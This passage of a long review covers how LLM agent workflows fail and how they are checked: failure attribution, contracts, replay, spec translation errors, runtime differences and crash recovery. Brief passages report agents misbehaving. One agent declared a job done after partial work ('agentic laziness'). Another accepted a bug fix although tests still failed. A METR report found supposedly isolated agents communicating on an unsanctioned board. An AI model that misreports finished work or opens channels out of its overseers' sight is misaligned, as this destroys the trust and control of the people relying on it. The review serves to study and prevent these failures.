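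Changing an agent system's design can prevent some failures. Cemri and colleagues tried two design changes in ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, and reported gains of 9.4% and 15.6%.

The mix of failures that researchers find depends on where they look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failures from academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The papers emphasise planning, reasoning and knowledge, whereas the GitHub reports mostly concern execution, tools, APIs (the interfaces through which programs call each other) and infrastructure. This may partly be because developers are more likely to publicly report a broken connection than a poor decision. In contrast, *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) finds that failures of the underlying platform, such as an unavailable service, are the smallest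 of its three groups. Most failures within single agents came from the model or its use of local resources, and other failures came from how the workflow connected the agents.

### Finding the step to blame

Once a run has failed, somebody has to decide which step was responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this by imagining a correction. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ′ be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake (i, t) is decisive if

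```
τ fails  and  τ′ succeeds
```

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure. In the kettle case, correcting the third operation's decision would make the run succeed, so that operation is at fault under the definition. But the developer needs to repair the instruction that left out the message, so the step at fault isn't always the part that needs fixing.

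Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the agent and step responsible for each failure. They had it read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. The table shows the average of its results with and without access to the correct final answer.

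| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Averaged over both kinds of system, the best method found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. On the hand-built system, a model that read the whole log came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of cases. On that system's longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the exact step.

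GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current one would do. Later methods still identify the faulty step less accurately than the responsible agent. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small Qwen model, many predictions for the hand-built system were more than 30 steps off. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, but finds that step accuracy remains well below agent accuracy.

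Narrowing the search helps to locate a failure. When Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4o name the responsible agent and then searched only that agent's steps, step accuracy on the hand-built system rose from 7.9% to 12.3%. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* similarly finds that analysts identify the cause much more easily when they know where the failure is and have a list of possible causes. Named steps and explicit variables should narrow the search in the same way, but none of these experiments tests this by comparing a group that has the workflow file with one that doesn't. Such a test could use the 443 failures from three visual workflow platforms in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), each of which comes with its configuration, trace and hand-labelled cause.

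Replay is a more direct way to assign blame, because a developer can make the correction that is only hypothetical in the definition. *MASIF* describes a system called DoVer that automates this. DoVer generates guesses about the cause of a failure, changes the run accordingly and checks whether it then succeeds.

### Checking a finished run against its contracts

Lean4Agent's third layer takes the trace of a finished run and tests whether each step satisfied its contract, so a violated condition can be traced to a particular step. Lean checks simple properties, such as whether a variable contains the required fields. Python programs check properties that depend on the outside world, such as whether a web address works. A language model judges the rest, and can use feedback such as error messages from software tests.

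A second system, LeanEvolve, then gives this diagnosis to a language model, which rewrites the relevant part of the workflow. AgentSPEX runs the revised workflow on the same problem. In one example, an agent fixed only the visible symptom of a bug in Django, a Python framework for websites. The third layer flagged the verification step, which had accepted the fix although some tests still failed. LeanEvolve changed the instructions to require tracing the whole chain of errors and running the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded. The repair worked even though the contract had identified the step that should have caught the mistake, not the earlier step where the agent made it while looking for the bug's cause.

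Wang and colleagues tested LeanEvolve on the 50 hard bug-fixing problems from their earlier comparison, using the three workflows that had passed the contract check. LeanEvolve also used unguided rewrites, in which a model revised the workflow without the contract diagnosis. They also compared guided with unguided repair on 20 questions about AI papers that the agent had failed at first.

| Model | Bug fixing, first attempt | Bug fixing, after LeanEvolve | Gain from guided repair alone | AI papers, unguided repair | AI papers, guided repair |
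|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 70.7% | 4.7 points | 18.3% | 25.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 3.3 points | 11.7% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 70.0% | 5.3 points | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0% | 65.3% | 4.0 points | 21.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3% | 60.0% | 8.0 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Average | 58.3% | 65.7% | 5.1 points | 15.3% | 22.3% |

(The paper's text says that bug fixing rose from 56.9% to 64.4%, but the results for the five models average 58.3% and 65.7%. The gain is 7.5 points either way. The paper also prints 22.33% for GLM-5's guided repair. Only 23.33% fits both the number of attempts and the reported average gain of 7 points.)

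The comparison on AI papers is the better evidence for contracts because both methods got a second attempt. All five models did better with guided repair. The reported percentages are consistent with 60 attempts per model, which would mean that guided repair succeeded in 67 of 300 attempts and unguided repair in 46. But with only 20 problems per model, a few unusual problems could account for much of the gap. Guided repair also included an extra analysis of the trace, partly by a language model, so a careful review without formal contracts might have helped as much.

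### Would simply trying again have worked?

In the bug-fixing test, a problem counted as solved if any attempt solved it, so the score could only rise. Rerunning the original workflow unchanged would have produced some of the gain. If a workflow solves a particular problem with probability p, the chance that it fails once and then succeeds is p(1 − p). This is 25% for a problem that the workflow solves half the time, and zero for one that it always or never solves. The gain from rerunning therefore depends on how many problems the workflow solves only some of the time, which Wang and colleagues don't report. They also don't report a score for rerunning the original workflow.

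An older experiment gives a rough idea of how much a second attempt helps on its own. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that a programming agent using GPT-4 solved 17.9% of problems on average in one attempt and 23.9% in two. That gain of 6.0 points compares with 5.1 for LeanEvolve's guided repairs and 7.5 for its full method.

LeanEvolve looks better when measured by the share of initially failed problems that were later solved. In the *SWE-agent* experiment, a second attempt solved about 7% of the problems that the first had failed, whereas LeanEvolve's guided repair solved 12% and its full method 18%. The experiments used different models and problems, so neither comparison is conclusive. Simply trying again could plausibly explain anywhere from a large part of LeanEvolve's gain to nearly all of it.

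The same randomness makes it hard to confirm a repair. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

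Suppose a faulty step in the shop's workflow fails in 30% of runs. One correct run after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the faulty version would also have succeeded 70% of the time. Nine correct runs in a row would be decent evidence, since the faulty version would produce them only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Selective replay makes it practical to repeat one step nine times. The developer should also test other recorded cases, in case the new instruction breaks refunds that used to work.

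### Tests with people

No published controlled study appears to compare how quickly or accurately people debug the same agent in a declarative specification and in ordinary code. The AgentSPEX survey comes closest, but it didn't measure how quickly its 23 participants could fix a bug. They saw one workflow in AgentSPEX and one in LangGraph, with the languages' names hidden, and found the AgentSPEX version clearer about which prompts the agent used, which would be useful in debugging. But they preferred LangGraph for complex workflows, where debugging is likely to be hardest, and some described it as "more rigorous". Participants were also asked what the workflows did, which could have tested their understanding, but Wang and colleagues don't report the answers.

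Other researchers have run controlled tests of whether a better view of the trace helps people debug. In the *AgentStepper* study, six people used the debugger and six read ordinary logs. The median score on questions about a trace was 67% with the debugger and 64% without. For one of two bugs, three of five people with the debugger found the fault within 12 minutes, compared with one of the six who used logs. If the debugger made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in five.

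Yan and colleagues found a larger effect. People who used VibeTrace's structured view answered 95% of questions about agents' runs correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds for people who used the native logs. This is the strongest evidence that organising a trace into steps helps people understand it. But VibeTrace gets its structure from the recorded actions, so the result doesn't show that the agent needs a declarative specification, and answering questions is only part of debugging.

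Few studies go as far as repairing the agent. *DiLLS* (2026) asked people to locate failures and suggest improvements, but the participants didn't test their suggestions. Eight people used AGDebugger to try to correct agents, after the researchers had given them a list of the errors. In *Insights Generator* (2026), 12 experts were randomly assigned one of two kinds of automatic report on an agent's traces and had up to 90 minutes to improve the agent. The same design would work for comparing a specification with Python code.

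### PayPal's development hours

Daunis gives the most specific figures for time saved. The comparison is between an agent in PayPal's declarative language and one in conventional code, with the same model and tools, on 1,000 customer sessions:

| Measure | Conventional code | Declarative language |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 78% | 89% |
| Average steps per task | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Response time that 95% of requests stay within | 240 ms | 185 ms |
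| Lines of code | 850 | 220 |
| Development time | 48 hours | 16 hours |
| Time to add a tool or change the workflow | 8.5 hours | 2.0 hours |

The paper's abstract claims a 60% cut in development time, but a drop from 48 to 16 hours is 67%, the figure in the conclusion. Daunis doesn't explain how the hours were measured, how many developers took part, or whether the same people built both versions. If they wrote the conventional version first, they would have understood the task better by the time they started the declarative one. The shorter modification time has the same problem, and it covers planned changes, not the search for an unknown fault.

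Over 1,000 sessions, the difference in completed tasks is too large for chance to explain, but this doesn't show that the language caused it. Daunis attributes the lower number of steps in one example mainly to running operations in parallel and choosing better paths, both of which are possible in ordinary code.

Daunis also claims that the system "improves error handling coverage by 85%", but the paper doesn't define this coverage, and none of the six measures in its evaluation concerns error handling. Daunis writes that declarative pipelines make an agent's logic easier to understand, but that runtime failures can be hard to trace because error reports pass through nested pipelines and concurrent tool calls.

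## How can an agent pass its checks and still be wrong?

Suppose the shop fixes the instruction that caused the kettle mistake, and the new workflow passes the graph search, the contract check and a week under the runtime monitor. The agent could still pay out $500 without approval, because each check compares the agent with something the shop wrote down, such as a rule or a graph. The shop may have written a rule that differs from what it meant, the runtime may not carry out the file the way the shop reads it, and the tools may do things the file doesn't mention. In all of these cases the checker reports no violations, just as it would for a correct agent.

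### Translating English into a formal language

Language models write many formal rules and contracts, so it matters how often they get the meaning right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls specification the field's bottleneck. It cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into a planning language described the same task as the English text. Dantas and colleagues warn that verifying a wrong specification gives false assurance.

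The figures originally come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). In PDDL, a domain file lists the possible actions, and a problem file gives the starting situation and the goal. A planner then searches for actions that lead from the starting situation to the goal. Suppose the goal in the text is to have block 3 on top of block 2, but the model writes `(on b2 b3)`. The file parses and the planner finds a plan, but the plan puts block 2 on top of block 3.

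One task can have many correct descriptions, so a word-by-word comparison with a reference file would be too strict. Zuo and colleagues instead turn the model's file and the reference file into graphs of objects and facts, add any facts that the goal implies, and look for a renaming of the objects that makes the graphs identical. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct by this test. Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after extra training on the benchmark's own examples.

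So the range covers two models from 2024 on three toy domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Many of the errors also arose because the models added object types to domains that have none, and accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems per setting. Each model had up to two rounds of repair. The ranges in the table cover prompts with and without a worked example.

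| Model | Files with a solution | Correct files |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Zuo and colleagues) | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65–83% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

The stronger models have nearly solved this benchmark, so the review's figures are out of date as a description of what models can do. (A perfect score on 60 problems is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. Planetarium's data has also been public since 2024, so the models may have seen it in training.)

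It is harder to tell how well the models handle numbers, which the shop's $100 rule requires. In PDDL 2.1, which adds quantities and durations, 93% to 100% of the files from the two stronger models passed every automatic check, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference. A match requires the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimise, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake, and Rosa and colleagues don't establish how many mismatches are real errors.

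Goals written by ordinary users are also less neat than those in a benchmark. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of their company, more than half of them from people with no experience of PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the facts and objects available, and the right response was to explain this. In 18 of the 270 such cases across the six models, the model wrote a formal goal anyway.

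The shop's equivalent would be the instruction "only refund honest customers". The database has no field for honesty, so a model might write `is_verified == True`. That rule parses and runs, but it only checks whether the customer has confirmed their identity.

### A rule that puts approval after the release

People make such mistakes too. Agentproof's rule for software releases, mentioned earlier, requires approval after the release. Xavier and colleagues call it "Deploy approval" and base it on the change-management controls in SOC 2, an auditing standard, so its purpose is presumably to have somebody approve new software before it goes live:

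```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

The rule fits the paper's grammar, and Xavier and colleagues report that it compiles.

The table shows the results for several orders of events. The third column follows the paper's state machine, which reports a violation only if a second deployment happens before an approval. The last column follows the literal formula, which requires a later approval for every deployment.

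| Order of events | Should pass? | Paper's state machine | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, deploy | Yes | Passes | Fails |
| Deploy, approve | No | Passes | Passes |
| Deploy, with no approval at all | No | Passes | Fails |
| Deploy, approve, deploy, approve | No | Passes | Passes |
| Approve twice, then deploy twice | Yes | Fails | Fails |

The printed state machine doesn't distinguish between the two orders, and the literal reading reverses them. It's not certain whether the software follows the state machine or the literal reading. Xavier and colleagues report that their static search caught a missing review after an email draft, but the printed state machine would catch this only if the workflow could draft a second email.

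The correct rule, "no deployment until approval", would need the form `a U b`, in which `a` must hold at every step until `b` happens. Here `a` would be "not a deployment", but the grammar allows "not" only in rules that forbid an event altogether. A developer could instead tag every event except deployments as, say, `harmless`, and write `harmless U tool:approve`. This rule rejects a run in which deployment comes before approval. However, it stops checking after the first approval, and it works only in the runtime monitor, because the static search uses tool names and node types instead of tags. The stricter human approval check on the graph is the better choice.

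The deployment policy needed an operator for past events, although Xavier and colleagues write that none of their 15 policies did. They missed this because the rule compiled without one. If the shop copied the pattern as `tool:issue_refund -> F tool:staff_approval`, the monitor would allow an unapproved $500 refund, as long as the agent issued only one.

### Configuration that parses

CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software automatically, has long experience with declarative files because its customers describe their build steps in YAML. Steyert-Woods (2026) writes in *AI agents know the popular DSLs. Here's how to teach them yours* that an agent can write such a language easily and still make subtle mistakes, because a file may parse even when its settings don't mean what the agent intended. Claude mostly gets the popular format GitHub Actions right from memory. In rarer languages,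 agents produce plausible YAML with a misspelled parameter or a type of machine that doesn't exist, and the error appears minutes later when the build fails. Most languages for specifying agents are newer and rarer than CircleCI's.

CircleCI's compiler follows version 1.1 of YAML, in which a bare `yes` or `off` is a true/false value, not a word. This could affect the shop if it writes the branching table for its $100 limit in YAML, with an entry `yes: approval`, and its runtime also follows version 1.1. The table would then contain an entry for the value true but none for the word "yes", though somebody reading the file would see nothing wrong. When the comparison tool returned "yes", the workflow would take the `default` path, which may lead straight to payment.

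Steyert-Woods improved matters by showing Claude error messages after every edit, from a checking program designed to agree with CircleCI's compiler. Claude then rewrote the configuration of CircleCI's own web app in one pass, removing more than 5,000 lines, and the first run succeeded. (A successful run is limited evidence that the two versions do the same thing, since a build can also succeed if the rewrite drops one of its tests.)

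The checking program needed repairs first, because it reported 770 errors when it first surveyed 599 configurations that worked in daily use. One bug caused 484 of these errors. The program looked for certain shared components in the wrong place, so it flagged everything that used them. Steyert-Woods considers a wrong error message worse than none, because an agent will try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

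Something similar may have happened in the planning experiments. On three further domains, GPT-4.1 mini's files matched the reference in 57% of cases after Rosa and colleagues gave the model feedback from their checks, down from 67% before.

### Catching a wrong rule early

A worked example can teach a model the conventions of a language. On those same three domains, one example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 67% to 98%. But on a different set of problems, GPT-4.1 mini got 84% of files right without an example and 71% with one.

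Counterexamples are useful because they show what a rule should reject. If Xavier and colleagues had tried their deployment rule on the first two rows of the table, they would have seen the problem at once. The shop could write down a few runs and the right verdict on each before anybody writes the rule:

- Staff approve $150 for order 5203, and the agent pays $150. Allow.
- The agent pays $150, and staff approve it afterwards. Block.
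- Staff approve $150 for order 5203, and the agent pays $150 on order 5204. Block.
- The agent pays $75 twice on the same order without approval. The shop has to decide.

The last case is valuable because the English policy left it unresolved. A model can also search for such cases automatically, as *Tether* does when it looks for a permitted run that breaks a stated property. Counterexamples helped differently in the experiment by Balyo and colleagues. Early versions of their prompt often led models to write goals for requests that the domain couldn't express, and the team reduced this by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

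Clarifying questions get missing information from the person who has it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites NL2Spec, a system that translates English requirements into temporal logic. It translated 86.1% of requirements correctly with a clarifying dialogue and 44.4% without one. These percentages fit 31 and 16 out of 36 requirements, so the sample was small. Someone having the shop's policy translated might be asked whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or each order.

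Review by a second language model is less reliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 generated files by hand and compared their verdicts with those of a model acting as critic. The critic agreed with them on 13 files, about what would be expected by chance. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as critic, and a stronger model might well do better. When money depends on a rule, though, someone who knows the refund policy should read the rule and the list of runs.

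### One file on four runtimes

Even when a specification is correct, the agent's behaviour depends on the software that runs it. Amini and colleagues ran the same Agent Spec files on four runtimes (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Oracle's own WayFlow). They tested the agents on 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, 1,534 questions from BIRD-SQL that the agent has to turn into database queries, and the retail tasks from τ²-bench. In every row below, the agent chose its own tool calls.

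| Benchmark and model | WayFlow | LangGraph | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 79.0% | 75.5% | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 77.6% | 54.9% | 82.3% |
| BIRD-SQL, GPT-4.1 | 54.1% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 64.7% | 71.5% | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 mini | 60.1% | 60.7% | 58.3% | 51.5% |

Amini and colleagues write that these results confirm "consistent behavior". All four runtimes ran the agents, and their scores are almost identical on BIRD-SQL, where tasks take only a few steps. On SimpleQA with Llama, however, the same file scored 27 points higher on CrewAI than on AutoGen. The order reverses for customer service, which is closest to the shop's use. With GPT-4.1, the chance of completing a task correctly in all four attempts was 52.6% on AutoGen and 38.6% on CrewAI.

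Much of the difference comes from text that isn't in the file. Each framework wraps the system prompt differently and adds instructions, so the model doesn't receive exactly what the shop wrote. The frameworks also differ in how they prompt for tool calls. AutoGen supports only models with a built-in format for tool calls, which put it at a disadvantage with Llama. Fixed workflows seem to transfer better, although Amini and colleagues could run them only on WayFlow and LangGraph. On SimpleQA, WayFlow scored 88.1% and LangGraph 85.3%. On BIRD-SQL, they scored 55.5% and 55.9%.

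Agent Spec comes with a conformance suite, a set of tests that a runtime should pass. It covers components such as agents, flows, branches, tool steps and steps that repeat for each item in a list. It includes example configurations for testing validation, and checks that configurations produce consistent results on different runtimes. These tests suit behaviour that software determines, such as a branch that should take the same path on every runtime when it receives "yes", but they can't make a model respond identically to four different prompts. Amini and colleagues want contributors to extend the suite. The functions they list as covered don't include recovery after a crash.

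### Resuming after a crash

A refund above $100 may wait overnight for approval. If the server restarts in the meantime, the runtime has to continue from its saved state. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out a contract for how frameworks should save, pause and resume a run, and tests the July 2026 versions of five frameworks against it: LangGraph, LlamaIndex's workflows, CrewAI, pydantic-graph and AutoGen.

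LangGraph's guarantee that resuming a run won't repeat a finished task's effect holds only in part. It holds when a run pauses for a person and then resumes, but if the process crashes, LangGraph runs the finished task again on resuming, even though it has already saved the task's result. Khan counted one effect at the time of the crash and two after resuming, with both SQLite and PostgreSQL. The effect was also repeated when Khan killed the process immediately after the save and resumed in a new one.

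LangGraph did recover predictably. When Khan varied the saved state that a crash left behind, LangGraph still reached the same result and repeated the same number of tasks.

In the shop example, the agent could pay a $150 refund and then pay it again after the server crashes. The graph search would have passed this workflow, because every path contains only one payment. The monitor would catch the second payment only if its list of used approvals had survived the crash. A better protection is to give each refund its own number and have the payment service refuse a second payment with the same number. Programmers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

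The shop might instead run its LangGraph workflow inside Temporal, an engine built to keep long processes going through crashes. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tried this with a three-node graph. The run failed because LangGraph reads settings from its environment while building the graph, which Temporal's sandbox forbids. It also failed without the sandbox. This failure is obvious straight away, unlike a double payment. Teams can still combine LangGraph and Temporal, but they have to write an extra layer between them.

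An application's own code can also break recovery. Chen and colleagues include two such cases among the 36 new bugs their tool found. In one project, a run could resume from a checkpoint saved by a graph with a different structure. If the shop added an approval step while a case was waiting overnight, a bug like this could let the case continue along the old route. In another project, all runs stored the ID of the paused run in the same place, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run. An employee at the shop might approve $150 for a coffee machine and release $900 for someone else's television. The developers have fixed both bugs.

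### Effects and channels outside the file

A tool can also do more than its description states. PDDL is a useful comparison because its actions have to declare their effects. Each action *a* has a list of facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and a list of facts that it makes false, del(*a*). If *s* is the set of true facts before the action, the set afterwards is

```
γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)
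```

Every fact on neither list stays unchanged. Suppose the shop declares that `look_up_order` only makes the order record available, but the real tool also reopens closed orders. A validator that applies the formula will treat a closed order as still closed after the lookup. It calculates from the declared lists without running the tool, so it can't detect the mistake.

Most agent languages require even less. An Agent Spec tool has a name, a description, inputs and outputs, but no list of effects, and the file contains no executable code from which a checker could infer them. Unless the author sets a flag such as `requires_confirmation`, only the names, descriptions, inputs and outputs distinguish a tool that reads an order from one that pays out money.

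An agent can also go wrong when someone else changes a web service it uses. Suppose the shop's payment provider counts in cents, so the refund tool converts $64 into 6,400 before sending the request. If the provider switches to dollars, the customer receives $6,400, even though the shop's specification hasn't changed. The call still passes the checks, because 64 is a number and is well below the monitor's limit.

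Xavier and colleagues point out that some frameworks let a program add agents or transitions to its workflow graph during a run. The results of the earlier check then apply only to the old graph, so the developer has to check the new one.

Agents may also communicate in ways that the file doesn't show. In Agent Spec, the shop can list which pairs of agents are allowed to contact each other. But if the support and billing agents can both edit the notes on an order, either can leave a message there, such as "manager approved this", without any transfer. Chen and colleagues found real projects that shared data by accident. One kept all its concurrent users' data in a single store, and another let simultaneous runs overwrite each other's login token. The evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation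 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

Permissions can enforce some declarations. If `look_up_order` connects to the database with a read-only account, the database will reject any attempt to reopen an order. Similarly, a separate store for each conversation prevents one customer's data from reaching another's conversation. The shop can also run each tool on a copy of its systems and compare the data before and after. This reveals only the undeclared effects that the tests trigger, and the shop has to repeat the tests when a tool or service changes.

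### What a passing check means for the refund agent

Suppose the version of the workflow with two refund tools passes the stricter human approval check. The shop can then say: "In this version of the graph, every path to `issue_large_refund` goes through `staff_approval`." That is a useful fact, and no amount of ordinary testing would establish it for every path. Stronger statements need further evidence:

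| The shop wants to say | What else it has to establish |
|---|---|
| Staff approved this amount for this order | The payment tool compares both with the shop's own approval record |
| Small refunds never exceed $100 | `issue_small_refund` rejects $101, and the payment provider still uses the same currency unit |
| The live agent follows the graph | The shop deployed the version it checked, and the runtime passes tests that include crashes and restarts |
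| The agent pays each refund only once | The payment service refuses a repeated refund number |
| No money leaves by another route | Only the two refund tools have access to the payment account |
| The rule matches the shop's policy | Somebody responsible for refunds has agreed with its verdict on a list of example runs |

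## Is an explicit workflow still worth writing as models improve?

The shop now has a workflow, contracts, monitor rules and a list of example runs, and somebody has to keep them all correct. That work would be harder to justify if next year's model could handle refunds from one paragraph of English. There are four main arguments against explicit workflows: nobody can plan open-ended tasks in advance, specification languages turn into poor programming languages, every change requires maintenance, and better models need less structure. Each is partly right about the route an agent takes to finish a task, but has much less force against limits on what the agent may do.

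Most people in this debate have a product or tool to promote. Anthropic sells access to Claude and a service for running agents, so it benefits when developers leave more decisions to the model. GitHub sells Copilot, its coding agent. The university team behind AgentSPEX recommends a language it built. CJ Brewer co-founded Swirls, which works on infrastructure for agents. Brewer believes that a business can't run on "roughly follow these instructions" and needs explicit permissions, outputs and approval points, according to *CJ Brewer*, Builder's Day's announcement of an October 2026 talk.

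### Tasks that nobody can map in advance

Suppose the shop wants an agent to find out why kettle returns doubled this spring. The cause could be a faulty batch, a new courier or a misleading product photo. Nobody can draw the workflow graph in advance, because each finding determines the next question.

Anthropic came to a similar view after building agents that write whole applications over several hours. One agent, the planner, expanded a short request into a description of the product. Anthropic told it not to write detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in them would spread to everything built afterwards. The other agents had to produce certain deliverables but decided how to produce them.

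A fixed route can also distort the results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that ran a long series of machine-learning experiments. The researchers blame some of its biases on the workflow they had imposed, which amounted to always building on the best result so far. They could fix these biases by changing the workflow, while the model's own biases were smaller but harder to change. Structured records, however, did help. For every hypothesis, the agent had to record its motivation, the relevant literature, the change, the budget and the outcome, and it used these records when proposing later experiments.

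*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes open tasks, which test whether an agent can discover a method, from heavily structured ones, which test whether it can carry out a method it has been given. The kettle investigation requires discovery, but the shop wants its refund agent to follow the method it has been given.

Direct comparisons are rare. In *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (2025), an agent that decided when to look things up got further than a fixed sequence designed by experts, though the gain depended heavily on the size of the model. The agent's prompt contained a rule to try fixing an error first and search for help only when stuck. An explicit workflow could express that rule as an `if` statement, so the agent may have got further because it had a better rule, not because it was free to choose.

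Open-ended tasks often contain parts that need no flexibility, and this is the best reply to the flexibility argument. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes "agentic laziness", in which Claude stops early and declares the job done, for example after 20 of the 50 items in a security review. A loop in ordinary code would go through all 50. If the kettle investigation involves reading 300 complaints, the shop can have a program go through the list and use the model only to interpret each complaint.

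*Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes a test in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in 116,000 lines of code. A single agent found 14 to 27 per run, while a system that divided the work among many agents consistently found 66. Anthropic was testing its own product. The many agents presumably also read far more, so the result doesn't show how much the structure contributed. Yang gives no figures for false alarms.

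### Configuration that turns into programming

Agent languages keep acquiring features. AgentSPEX, for example, has branches, loops and an `increment` operation that adds to a number. Python has all of these, along with mature tools for testing and debugging, so a programmer may well ask why anyone would write workflows in YAML. Most participants in the AgentSPEX survey also preferred a Python framework for complex workflows.

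In *Dynamic Workflows*, Sizikov (2026) raises a related complaint about a support system whose procedure was written in a Markdown file that "pretends to be a program". Sizikov would rather use a programming language, and has little enthusiasm for another visual editor in which people draw the steps.

The reply is that a restricted language is easier to check because it is restricted. But developers can also impose restrictions on an ordinary language, and Anthropic does this in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code's workflows are JavaScript programs, with some of JavaScript's freedom removed:

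- A program can't read the clock or generate random numbers, so a restarted run repeats the same calls to agents.
- The header with the workflow's name and description may contain only fixed values, so other software can read it as data.
- If the program specifies a format for an agent's answer, Claude Code looks for contradictions in the format before it starts the agent. For example, it rejects a format that both requires and forbids the same field.

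The complaint about poor programming languages is a good argument against continually adding features to YAML, but a weaker one against having a part that software can read and check, since that part can sit inside a JavaScript file.

### The cost of every change

If the shop starts selling gift cards, somebody has to add a refund route for them, revise the contracts and monitor rules, and rerun the checks. With a free-text prompt, they might only need to add a sentence.

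Structure is also hard to remove. When Anthropic tried to simplify its application-building system, it first made radical cuts and couldn't match the original's performance. It also couldn't easily tell which parts mattered, so it started again and removed one component at a time.

Developers could have a model maintain the workflow, but it may not do this well. *Chat2Workflow* (April 2026) tested 15 models on writing workflows and then revising them as the user's requirements changed. Most models' workflows got worse over the first three rounds, both at passing the benchmark's checks and at doing what the user wanted. Newer models may do better.

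Prompts need maintenance too. In the case study of the machine-learning agent, the researchers rewrote its instructions whenever its behaviour drifted, and found that this kept it on task more reliably than changing the model did. *The Orchestrator That Runs My Repos Is Now Open Source* (Holloran, 2026) describes an agent whose program is a Markdown file, and includes a section on testing "a program written in prose". The sentence about gift cards is quick to write, but the shop would still have to test whether it changed how the agent handles kettles.

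### Do stronger models gain less from structure?

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that the structure around a model encodes assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic added resets that cleared the text. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and the resets became "dead weight".

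The same thing happened with the application builder. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic had divided the work into blocks of one feature each. Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without the blocks, so Anthropic dropped them. It kept the planner, because without one the agent built applications with fewer features. It also kept a separate testing agent, which found that the record button in a music program switched on and off but recorded nothing. Anthropic concluded that the useful structure "moves" as models improve and doesn't shrink. These observations come from a few builds, without a controlled comparison.

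*Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of models doing the same tasks with no workflow, a good workflow, and a plausible but misleading one. Another model wrote each workflow as a list of goals, and a separate verifier checked it. Software didn't enforce the goals, so the models could depart from them. The table shows the results on office automation tasks (AutomationBench), competition mathematics (AIME 2026) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

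| Tasks | Model | No workflow | Good workflow | Bad workflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | GLM 5.2 | 45.6% | 62.4% | 43.2% |
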